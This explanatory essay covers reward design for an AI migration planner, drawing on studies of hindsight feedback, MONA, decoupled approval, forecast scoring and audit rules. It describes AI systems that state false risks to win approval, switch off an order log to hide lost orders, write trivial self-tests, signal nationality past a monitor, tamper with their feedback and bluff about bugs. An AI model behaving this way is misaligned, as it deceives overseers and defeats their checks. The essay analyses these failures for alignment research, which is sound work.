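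The late checkpoint behaved more like a planner that adjusts to its reviewer than one with a fixed habit of writing low figures. A developer could tell the two apart by giving the same migration to copies of the planner with opposite beliefs about what the reviewer rewards, then comparing the risks each copy states.

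## Approving before the outcome is known, and after

A reviewer who approves the database migration on Monday morning is judging a forecast. This is *foresight feedback*, a rating given before the consequences are visible. If the reviewer waits a week and rates the migration with the order records open, they are judging the result, which is *hindsight feedback*. Two papers from January 2025 make opposite recommendations about which to use. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should see what followed before they give a rating, while *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that observed outcomes should stay out of the reward.

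### Two values for the same plan

Let $z$ be the reviewer's state of mind after reading the planner's text and $s$ the true state of the world. Write $\mathrm{EU}(s,z)$ for the benefit the reviewer can expect when the world is in state $s$ and they act on $z$. The *foresight value* averages this benefit over the reviewer's own beliefs $b$, and the *hindsight value* averages it over the predictions $P^W$ of a separate world model, a program that simulates what happens next:

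$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\right], \qquad \overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\left[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\right]$$

The planner's text affects $z$ in both formulas because it affects what the reviewer decides to do. The text also affects the prediction of how that decision turns out, but only in the foresight value. The world model has its own information, $z^W$, and Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt so that the AI's words can't influence it.

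As before, a clean migration is worth 1 and a lost day of orders −4, so the plan is worth 0.5 at the true risk of 10%. A reviewer who believes a stated risk of 5% expects 0.75, so the false figure raises the planner's foresight feedback by 0.25. Now suppose the outcome comes from a simulator that doesn't use the stated risk and is itself inaccurate, with the orders lost in only 8% of runs. The average value after the simulated outcome is 0.6, whether the planner states 5%, 10% or no figure.

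An inaccurate simulator can remove the planner's reward for giving a false figure, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the planner says. Liang and colleagues call this use of simulated outcomes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They simulate the outcomes because exposing real people to bad ones would be costly and ethically difficult.

### The simulated shop, before and after the purchase

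Their main experiment used a shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where only the assistant can see whether a product has the feature the customer needs. The assistants were again Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcome. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In each comparison, the customer dealt with two stores and picked the one with the more satisfying service. In the hindsight version, the customer learned before picking whether the product they had bought had the feature.

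True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product had the feature, true utility was the price of the cheapest product with that feature divided by the price paid. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7b, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

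| Feedback in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-2-7b itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought a product without the feature they needed. Customers would have done better on average by leaving without buying anything. The weaker simulator produced most of the stronger one's improvement, as expected from the argument about harmless errors. But a developer who tracked only satisfaction would have concluded that hindsight had made the assistant worse.

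These customers were simulated, so Liang and colleagues checked the simulation against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the human majority every time and took the same action as the participants 95% of the time, but ten shopping decisions are a narrow test. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that language models playing students with a misconception tend to abandon it when they get feedback and solve the problem instead. A simulated reviewer might likewise drop a false belief that a real reviewer would keep, which would make the simulated outcome look better than the real one.

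The human study used 200 participants and another ten scenarios. People chose questions from a menu, read answers the trained models had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service on a five-point scale, learned whether the product met their requirement, and rated it again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
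| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome was known, the model trained on immediate ratings and the model trained on hindsight ratings were practically indistinguishable to the people they advised. A plan reviewer gives approval at that same point. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the model trained on hindsight, but not for the model trained on immediate ratings. In this study, then, immediate ratings were informative only about the model that had not been trained to raise them.

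### Keeping outcomes out of the reward

Hindsight feedback assumes that the outcome is harder to manipulate than the reviewer's opinion. That was true in the shop, because the assistant couldn't change what a television could do. But a planner with access to company servers could switch off the old server's order log as an early "clean-up" step, then run a migration that loses orders. The report afterwards would show no losses. Switching off the log helps the planner only if the migration loses orders, which the log would otherwise have recorded.

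Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy that earns its reward only through two or more steps together. A single undesired action that earns high reward is *single-step reward hacking*. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), aims to remove the incentive for multi-step reward hacking even when nobody can detect it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it. MONA credits it only with what it earns immediately:

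$$\text{ordinary: } \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big], \qquad \text{MONA: } \max_\pi \; r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $i$ is the current step, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer must predict this usefulness without using the action's actual results. A planner that switched off the order log would get no reward for that step from the clean report at the end. It would get approval only if the overseer thought switching off the log was a good idea.

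The main theorem uses a causal diagram, in which an agent has an *incentive to control* something if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward used to train that decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. MONA doesn't use later rewards to train the decision, so the paths run only through the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval.

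An agent trained with MONA is still rewarded for approval, and Farquhar and colleagues write that it can gain by "making a human rater think the action will lead to desirable outcomes". They also allow the agent to explain why its action is a good idea before it receives approval, and add that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. A risk and cost statement is an explanation of this kind. When a reviewer approves a whole plan at once, writing the plan is a single step, so MONA does not protect against a plan that states a 10% risk as 5%.

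### An agent that writes its own tests

In the clearest demonstration of MONA, researchers trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 649 programming problems. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests, and another model scored them from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct. Nobody scored whether the tests covered the problem. The model then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The researchers trained ten copies with each method and told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something left to learn.

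After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had begun to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. A real sorting function would also have passed all ten tests, but this program was eight characters shorter, which added 0.016 to the reward. Later in training, the agent's programs returned a constant.

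The MONA agent's tests and programs were scored the same way as the ordinary agent's, but training did not credit its tests with the program's later success. It kept writing varied tests and sorted the list properly. Its measured reward was lower than the ordinary agent's, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

A company that lets the planner choose the checks for the migration it plans has the same problem as the developer in this experiment. If passing those checks earns reward, training favours checks that any migration would pass. But the evidence comes from settings built to have such a loophole. In another setting, an auction, Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried colluding but then settled on honest bidding, much as they did under MONA.

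### When approval depends on outcomes

In a simulated loan office, Farquhar and colleagues found that the manipulation came back when they changed MONA to base approval on evidence about what an action leads to.

The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. After ordinary training, the agent scored above that limit. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and a monitor for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing.

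MONA prevented the agent from signaling nationality through tone when a rater judged the summary by itself. The researchers then gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as approval in place of the rater's judgment. The agent quickly learned to signal nationality through tone again, because the frozen model responded to tone without being trained to.

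The methods in the two papers therefore protect against different failures. Feedback before the outcome rewards a planner for raising the reviewer's expectations, as a false estimate of 5% does. Feedback after the outcome removes this reward, but lets the planner gain by influencing the measurement or the people whose later decisions produce the result. Farquhar and colleagues cite *RLHS* and regard the loan result as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback. They prefer to use foresight feedback and address single-step hacking in other ways, such as giving raters better tools.

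Their preference applies to future systems with far more than human ability, and they advise against using MONA for current ones. For an ordinary migration, the choice depends on whether the planner can influence the evidence of success. The planner can't alter a payment provider's records of the day's orders, so a rating based on them is hard to manipulate. If the planner writes the completion report itself, hindsight feedback based on that report is little better than approving another plan.

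A follow-up paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), tried to replace MONA's ideal overseer with a learned one in a small grid game from the original paper. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with a box and then score twice. In the original data, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. MONA with perfect approval reduced this to zero and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of games.

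Heath trained simple classifiers to supply the approval. The best run also had no hacking, but the agent did what it should in only 11.9% of games. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. It is unclear whether longer training would bring back competence, cheating or both.

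### Whether simulated outcomes escape both problems

A simulator seems to offer the benefits of both methods, since the planner cannot get a better result from it through persuasion or interfere with the real order log. The extent of these benefits depends on what the simulator takes as input and which parts of the world it includes.

| What determines the reward | Gain from stating 5% instead of 10% | Gain from switching off the order log |
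|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's approval of the plan | Yes | Only if the reviewer approves of the step |
| The measured result of the real migration | None once the plan is running | Yes |
| The result in a simulator | None if the simulator ignores the figure | Only if the simulation includes the log |

Simulation was easy in the shop because the program only had to look up the features of the product the customer had chosen. To simulate a migration, a program has to read the steps, which the planner wrote along with the risk figure. If the simulator is a language model, a smooth account of the copying step may cause it to miss the gap, just as it does the reviewer. The risk figure can be left out of the simulator's prompt, but the steps can't, because the simulator needs them to predict what will happen. Running the steps on a copy of the database avoids this problem because the computer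 executes only the commands, so the planner's description doesn't affect the result.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves. The least safe is a full replay of ordinary reinforcement learning. The fourth and fifth use simulated outcomes. In the fourth, the overseer continues from the agent's action in the simulator, so the agent can nudge the overseer towards completing its manipulation, as with the loan summaries. In the fifth, the agent continues instead, which gives it almost the same incentives as ordinary training, except that it gains nothing from real-world weaknesses that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

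A planner can also learn what the simulator leaves out, without persuading anyone. If the simulator does not model busy trading days, training will favour migrations that fail only on those days.

Scoring risk statements against a simulator can also teach a planner to understate risk, even if no reviewer ever reads the plan. Suppose a developer rewards the planner for stating a risk that matches how often the simulated migration fails. If the simulator loses orders 2% of the time, a planner that correctly estimates the true risk at 10% would get a higher reward for writing 2%. The shop example suggests that an imperfect simulator is fairly safe for comparing pieces of advice, but it is a poor standard for a forecast's accuracy when the planner has better evidence than the simulator provides.

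### Protecting the channel but not the judgment

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an older method for cases where an agent might interfere with its feedback. The central problem is an action that corrupts its own rating. For instance, an agent might press a button that adds ten points to whatever score the supervisor gives. If training credits the extra points to the button press, the agent learns to press the button.

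*Decoupled approval* separates the action that the agent takes from the action that the supervisor rates. At each moment the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely. If the action that the agent carried out has added an amount $c$ to the rating $\delta(k)$, the average update is

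$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\right] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(k)\right]$$

The right-hand term splits into two factors because $c$ depends on $a$, which the agent drew separately from $k$. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, so raising some lowers others. The corruption still occurs, but on average it doesn't favour any action.

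Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game where an agent collected apples and could change its score by moving two blocks, because the distance between them determined its feedback. An ordinary agent tampered with its feedback in 78% of episodes. Rewarding approval of single actions reduced this to 18%, and decoupling reduced it to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose feedback was out of reach. Using a learned detector to penalise tampering failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time without triggering it.

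Plan review already provides much of the protection that decoupling gives. Uesato and colleagues explain decoupling by comparing it with a scheme in which the agent sends the supervisor a written proposal, receives a score and only then acts, so the action can't corrupt the score. They consider this scheme impractical to use for every small action, and use decoupling so that the supervisor doesn't have to be present each time.

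The written proposal can still mislead, and decoupling does nothing about that. Replace the corruption $c$ with an amount $u(k)$ by which the wording of plan $k$ raises its own rating. The extra term is now

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[u(k)\right]$$

so training increases the average amount of persuasion, whichever plan the company happens to run. Uesato and colleagues exclude this case from their proof. They assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate, and they name "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback on themselves, as a violation of their other main assumption. In the game, a program trained on the true reward supplied the approval, so the agent had no human judgment to mislead.

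### Outcomes that come late or rarely

Hindsight feedback is only as good as the length of time it covers. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on what an evaluator can miss after watching for $N$ periods. If the reward in each period lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

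With weekly rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, each week counts for 90% as much as the one before. After 40 weeks, at most 0.13 of a possible total of 10 remains unseen. If the discount factor is 0.99, up to 66 of a possible 100 remains unseen after the same period. A developer who cares about how the new server performs over several years can't get a dependable hindsight rating in the first few months.

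One answer is to train on events whose outcomes are already known. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B to forecast real events from information available beforehand, scoring its forecasts against what happened. They used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Training improved the average score by 27% and halved the model's calibration error. The trained model also outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

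A company could do something similar with old migrations by giving the planner the server logs as they stood the day before each one. However, its records would cover only approved plans. A planner's forecast also helps determine whether the migration goes ahead, whereas a language model's predictions don't affect whether news events happen.

Rare losses create a different difficulty. The Brier score is *strictly proper*, meaning the honest probability has the best average score. For a 10% risk, an honest planner has an average penalty of 0.09, while one that always writes 0% has an average penalty of 0.10. But the false figure scores better in the nine runs out of ten that go well. Training can still find the honest probability without anyone verifying individual figures, because it averages over many plans, but it needs a lot of them to detect a difference of 0.01. Xu et al. (2026) also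 warn, in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises whatever happened. A planner could learn from nine successful migrations that its reasons for dismissing the risk were sound.

The small penalty matters even more if approval also earns reward. In the earlier example, each percentage point added to the stated risk lowered the approval rate by 0.04. Let the developer reward approval and subtract $w$ times the Brier penalty, with the outcome known for every plan. For a true risk $q$ and a stated risk $p$, the planner earns on average

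$$1 - 4p - w\left[(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\right]$$

which is highest at $p = q - 2/w$. Holding the understatement to one percentage point takes a $w$ of 200. A penalty based on the natural logarithm of the stated probability punishes errors about rare events more heavily, and a weight of about 33 would be enough at a 10% risk. Both rules have the same best answer when accuracy is the only reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) examines how the choice among such rules affects training when everything else stays the same.

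Late outcomes can also inform a planner without changing its weights. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a benchmark that replays weeks of real events for agents to act in, includes a memory that grows each simulated day, recording what the agent committed to, how things turned out, and statistics such as the number of false alarms. A planner with such a record could see, for example, that its last twenty migrations took 40% longer than it had stated. It might correct its next estimate, but if it is still rewarded for approval, training can teach it to ignore the record.

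### Plans that never run

A rejected migration has no outcome, so a developer who wants to score forecasts must choose what reward the planner gets when its plan is rejected. No single reward is neutral. For example, suppose a reviewer approves any plan with a stated risk of 5% or less, and the planner receives minus the Brier penalty if the migration runs.

| Reward for a rejected plan | Planner whose true risk is 10% | Planner whose true risk is 2% |
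|---|---|---|
| −1 | States 5% | States 2% |
| 0 | States more than 5% | States more than 5% |
| −0.0475 | States more than 5% | States 2% |

When the penalty for rejection is 1, the riskier planner does better by claiming 5% and accepting an average penalty of 0.0925. When rejection has no penalty, even the safe planner prefers to be rejected, because any forecast that somebody checks has some penalty on average. The rejection penalty that works is 0.0475, which is the average penalty for an honest planner whose risk is exactly 5%. It works only if the developer knows the reviewer's threshold and the planner gains nothing else from approval. It also gives the planner no reason to be accurate above the threshold, where claims of 10% and 50% receive the same penalty.

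*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with forecasters who have a stake in the decision, and proposes payments that offset it. In training, the developer creates that stake by rewarding approval. Giving rejected plans an equal reward would have the same effect as never rewarding approval.

A planner rewarded only for accuracy can still gain by lying when its forecasts determine which plan is tried. Suppose a company can recover a damaged backup by two methods, one that works 10% of the time and another that works 50% of the time. If the planner reports both rates honestly, the company tries the better method, and the planner's average penalty for inaccuracy is 0.25. If it claims that the better method works only 5% of the time, the company tries the other one, and the average penalty falls to 0.09 because a likely failure is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the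 lie because the company never tries the better method.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) attributes scoring rules' failure to guarantee honest forecasts to the decision maker taking only one option and so observing only one outcome. According to the results collected in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), when the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats the options alike can guarantee honesty even about the chosen one. Guaranteeing honesty about every option requires giving each some chance of being tried.

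The company could follow the better-looking forecast 90% of the time, try the other method 10% of the time, and divide each score by the probability of the trial that produced it. The two methods then count equally on average. An honest planner receives an average penalty of 0.34, compared with 0.54 for one that lies about the better method. For migrations, the equivalent is to audit a random share of the rejected plans by running them on a copy of the database. Dividing by the probability makes the reward noisy, because a plan with a 1% chance of being tried has its score multiplied by 100 when it is tried.

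The same failure appeared in the simulated shop. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant trained on hindsight said that only a \$950 model had them, although a \$770 model did too. The customer bought the \$950 model, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain, because the feedback didn't cover products they hadn't bought. Liang and colleagues present this as a shortcoming of showing evaluators only part of the outcome. A planner trained on hindsight could similarly describe the migration it recommends accurately but leave out a cheaper one.

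Competition between forecasters can expose some of these lies without random trials. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) studies forecasters who gain only what their rivals lose, paired with a decision maker who can act on the most optimistic forecast. If two planners claim that the better recovery method works 5% of the time, one can switch to the honest 50%. The company then tries that method, and the honest planner outscores its rival by about 0.2 on average. Two copies of the same model might both believe the false 5% figure, and then neither would have a reason to switch.

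## Paying for assurances that cannot be checked and for risks that can

An AI planner can promise that its migration plan carries no serious risk, or it can disclose a fault, such as the gap in the copying step that loses orders. A trial copy that loses a single order proves that the fault is real. But no number of clean trials proves that a plan has no faults, so rewarding the promise rewards false promises as well as true ones. Whether training favours the promise or the disclosure depends on how much reward each receives.

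Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this choice with short programs instead of plans. A model reads a Python function and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and supplies an input on which it fails. Calling it correct always earns $b$, while calling it buggy earns $r$ if the function fails on that input and nothing otherwise. Half of the functions contained a bug. The researchers could have caught every false verdict of "correct" by running hidden tests, but they left the tests out of the reward so that each buggy function would represent one whose bug the tests miss.

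A model that bluffs by calling a buggy function "correct" therefore always earns the reward, while one that reports the bug earns it with probability $p$, the share of the model's failing inputs that the checker confirms.

### The honesty threshold

Suppose that $k$ of the model's $n$ answers about a buggy function are bluffs and the rest are bug reports. Measured against the group's average, which training uses as its baseline, their expected rewards are

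$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{report}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

Training therefore favours bug reports when $pr/b$ is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. Many training programs also divide by the spread of the group's rewards, which moves the threshold.

This comparison leaves out the functions that really are correct. Training rightly reinforces "correct" on those, but the model makes both judgments with much of the same machinery, so the lesson spills over to the buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about bugs exactly when

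$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ is the strength of the spillover from correct functions relative to the push from the buggy functions themselves. It is large at first, while the model still gives both verdicts on many correct functions, and shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for them. The rate $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate $p$ with more weight on functions that still get both verdicts, because training has nothing to compare when a function always gets the same verdict.

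The researchers tested the simpler threshold, $pr/b = 1$, in seven conditions: four with logic puzzles, two with code, and one with school mathematics, where "I don't know" was the safe answer. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. No run above the threshold collapsed. Both code models collapsed in every run at 0.95 or lower, finally reporting at most 3% of the bugs. However, the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each code setting once.

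The collapsed models could still tell the cases apart. In the logic puzzles, a model had to decide whether a goal followed from given facts and rules, and bluffing meant claiming that it did without a valid proof. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity, and they later applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of that model. It still scored a goal that followed above one that didn't in 92% to 99% of random pairs. If a planner collapsed in the same way, teaching it more about databases would not restore the missing risks.

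### Why the check matters

The control was a *lottery* reward, given at random for the honest verdict, as often as the starting model's evidence would have passed the check. Both rewards had the same average value at the start, but only the checker's reward increased as the evidence improved.

In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed. Of the checker runs, five stayed honest or recovered, two ended in between, and two collapsed. At $pr/b = 0.95$, for example, the success rate on one set of puzzles rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted $pr/b$ above 1 before honest answers had disappeared. The checker could only save runs that started close to the threshold, and those that started at 0.80 still collapsed.

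A reviewer who gives enough credit for any plausible-sounding risk teaches the planner to mention risks, but gives it no incentive to get better at finding real ones.

Even above the threshold, honesty can fall before it rises, because $\kappa$ starts high. With $pr/b = 1.25$, one code model reported 66% of bugs before training, none at step 30, and 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped at step 40 would have concluded that the reward had failed. Training only on buggy functions removes the spillover. In the one run that used this method, the model reported 92% of bugs by step 10, but by step 30 it called every correct function buggy.

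Bottman and Oblomkov recommend giving a large reward for confirmed reports at first, then reducing it once the model's success rate has improved enough to support a lower reward ratio. In their test on harder puzzles, models that started with a phase in which only valid evidence earned a reward stayed at least 67% honest throughout three later runs at a lower ratio. When the same model was trained at that ratio from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before ending between 20% and 47%.

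### Invented faults

Too large a reward for reporting bugs can make models call more correct functions buggy. The researchers used measurements made before training to predict that both code models would start doing this once $pr/b$ passed about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of correct functions correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct, even though a bug report on a correct function never earned a reward.

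The mathematics task went wrong in a similar way. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the threshold value, the model answered "I don't know" to at least 99% of the problems, including all those it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training. A planner heavily penalized for every mistaken risk estimate might learn to write "risk unknown" on every plan.

Models trained to find faults can report faults that don't exist. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which trained critics found more bugs than unaided people but also made some up. A person working with a critic made up fewer bugs than the critic alone. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a model learning to judge mathematical solutions soon called nearly all of them wrong when its training data were unbalanced. Training it on equal numbers of right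 and wrong solutions fixed the problem. The mix of sound and faulty plans in training may therefore matter as much as the size of the reward.

### The same arithmetic for a planner

Nobody has run the experiment on plans, so applying the threshold to a planner is only an analogy. Suppose a planner earns $b$ for saying "no serious risk" and $r$ for naming a fault that a trial copy confirms, and trials confirm 40% of the faults it names. The break-even ratio is then $r/b = 2.5$. The last column of the table also assumes that sound plans exert as much pull as correct functions did in the code experiments, where $1 + \kappa$ was equivalent to a $pr/b$ of about 2.1.

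| $r/b$ | $pr/b$ | Before counting $\kappa$ | With the pull measured on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | Favours the empty assurance | Disclosure probably collapses |
| 3 | 1.2 | Favours disclosure | Disclosure dips, then may recover |
| 6 | 2.4 | Favours disclosure | Disclosure rises, but sound plans acquire invented faults |

A developer can also raise $p$, for example with better test equipment. If the planner could then prove 60% of the faults it names, a ratio of 2 would give 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which favours disclosure.

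When approval is part of the reward, the reviewers determine what an assurance is worth to the planner. In an earlier example, they approved 80% of the plans that never mentioned the lost orders and 60% of those that did. Disclosure therefore reduces the planner's reward by an average of 0.2 of an approval. If a disclosed fault has a 40% chance of being confirmed, the developer must add more than 0.5 of an approval to the reward for each confirmed fault to outweigh that loss.

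The reward also works only for risks that a test can confirm. One lost order proves that the copying step has a gap, but not that the chance of losing a day of orders is 10%. A planner could name the gap, collect the reward and still put the risk at 1%, so that estimate has to be scored against outcomes.

### Audits that follow the disclosures

A reviewer with time for only a few checks will naturally check the risks that the plan lists. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this rewards leaving things out. In its setting, a model answers a question and then rates how strongly each part of the question influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. A checker replaces one part at a time, usually three times, and records the share of replacements that change the answer. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and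 that share.

If the checker tests every part equally often, the true rating scores best on average. But if it tests parts in proportion to their ratings, a part rated zero is never tested or penalised. Even an honest rating above zero incurs some penalty when tested, because three trials give only a rough estimate. For a part that changes the answer half the time, this penalty averages 0.083. A simulated agent that maximised its expected score rated 36.9% of the parts zero.

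Zhang and colleagues also examined a completeness bonus, given for each reported part that the checker tests. The bonus gave the agent a reason to report parts that had no influence. With a bonus of $B$, a rating $x$ for such a part earns $B - x^2$ when tested, which is positive for any $x$ below $\sqrt{B}$. Higher ratings also attract more tests, so the agent settled on a rating of about 0.39 for parts whose true influence was zero. A company that rewards the planner for every risk it lists could expect the same padding.

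Random audits counteract the agent's incentive to stay silent. When the checker reserved 10% of its tests for parts chosen without regard to the agent's ratings, about 98% of the ratings became truthful, without requiring more tests. When the checker chose all its tests this way, every rating was truthful. The proof for the 10% rule shows only that honesty is better for the agent than complete silence, and the researchers used simulations to check partial distortions.

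A 10% share may be far too small for rare risks. Suppose a plan has several equally likely risks, each with probability $q$, and the reviewer audits a risk by running $n$ trial copies and penalising the squared error. An honest statement incurs an average penalty of $q(1-q)/n$ per audit. A silent plan incurs $q^2$ more than that, but receives only the random share $\alpha$ of the audits. Honesty therefore beats silence when

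$$\alpha > \frac{1-q}{nq + 1 - q}$$

| True risk | Trials per audit | Random share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 3 | 25% |
| 10% | 3 | 75% |
| 10% | 81 | 10% |

A small share of random audits is enough for a fault that appears in nearly every trial. For the 10% chance of losing orders, the company would have to make most of its audits random or run many more trials.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five commercial models without training them. When the models were shown the expected payoff of each possible report, they almost always chose the silent report under proportional audits and the truthful one under random audits. When they were given only a description of the audit rule, they adapted to it much less. So a poor audit rule may look harmless in a trial with current models, even though training would reinforce silent reports if they scored better.

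### How often audits must catch a false statement

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, set out the payoffs for an agent that might lie to get a bad proposal approved. It gains $V$ if the lie succeeds and loses $L$ if an audit catches it, which happens with probability $p$. Here $p$ covers both the chance of an audit and the chance that the audit finds the lie. Producing a statement also has a cost, $C$, so the expected payoffs are

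$$U_{\text{misreport}} = (1-p)V - pL - C_{\text{misreport}}, \qquad U_{\text{honest}} = -C_{\text{honest}}$$

Honesty pays at least as well when $U_{\text{honest}} \ge U_{\text{misreport}}$, which rearranges to

$$p\,(V+L) \;\ge\; V - C_{\text{misreport}} + C_{\text{honest}}$$

The inequality printed in the paper has the wrong sign on both cost terms, given the paper's own payoffs. It wrongly requires audits to catch more lies as the cost of lying rises and fewer as the cost of honesty rises.

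In the migration example, let $V = 1$ and $L = 2$. Writing "no serious risk" lowers the planner's payoff by 0.1, while running a trial and reporting what it found lowers it by 0.4. The correct condition requires audits to catch at least 43% (1.3/3) of false statements, but the printed one requires only 23% (0.7/3). With a 30% detection rate, a false statement gives an average payoff of $0.7 - 0.6 - 0.1 = 0$ and an honest one gives −0.4, so the planner gains by lying even though the rate satisfies the printed condition. If an audit finds four out of five omissions, the company has to audit about 54% of plans to reach the 43% threshold.

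These payoffs assume that a plan that honestly reports a serious risk earns nothing. If reviewers approve half of such plans, they earn 0.5 on average and the required detection rate falls to 27%. Reviewers willing to accept a clearly stated risk therefore need fewer audits than reviewers who reject every plan that mentions one.

Bańka and Chudziak tested their audits on two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader who proposed deals and a risk manager who approved them. The manager's rules were to reject unclear proposals by default if they had no checkable claims. When the trader attached no claims, the manager approved at most about 9% of deals just within the risk limit. When the trader attached claims about the deal's purpose and its compliance with the limits, the manager approved about 96% or more, even when nobody audited the claims.

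The experiment provides little evidence about deterrence. With audits on 30% of proposals, the chance of catching a lie was at most 30%. Ignoring the small cost of writing, deterring lies required a 33% chance of detection in the standard setting and 67% in a setting with a larger gain from lying and a smaller penalty. Lying should have been profitable in both, yet at most 0.4% of approved deals broke the limits. The trader had not been trained on these payoffs, and something other than the audits must have kept it largely honest. A planner trained on the same payoffs might behave differently.

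### When planners pad their budgets

A low cost estimate helps the planner only if reviewers care about cost. If they approve generous budgets and the developer penalises overruns, the planner gains by *padding*, which means asking for more than it expects to need.

Research on company budgets usually starts from this problem. *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals* (Douthit and Stevens, 2015) uses a model in which only the subordinate knows what a project will cost. The subordinate proposes a budget, the superior approves or rejects it, and the subordinate keeps whatever the project doesn't use. If both care only about money, the subordinate asks for as much as possible and the superior accepts any budget that leaves some profit.

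People padded less than that in the experiments, especially when the proposal had to state the project's cost as a fact rather than just offer the superior a share of the profit. This effect of honesty was strong when subordinates couldn't see what the superior earned, and weaker when they could. Many companies nonetheless pay managers for meeting their budgets. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argues that this leads superiors and subordinates to lie when they draw up the budgets, and destroys the unbiased information the company needs to coordinate its work.

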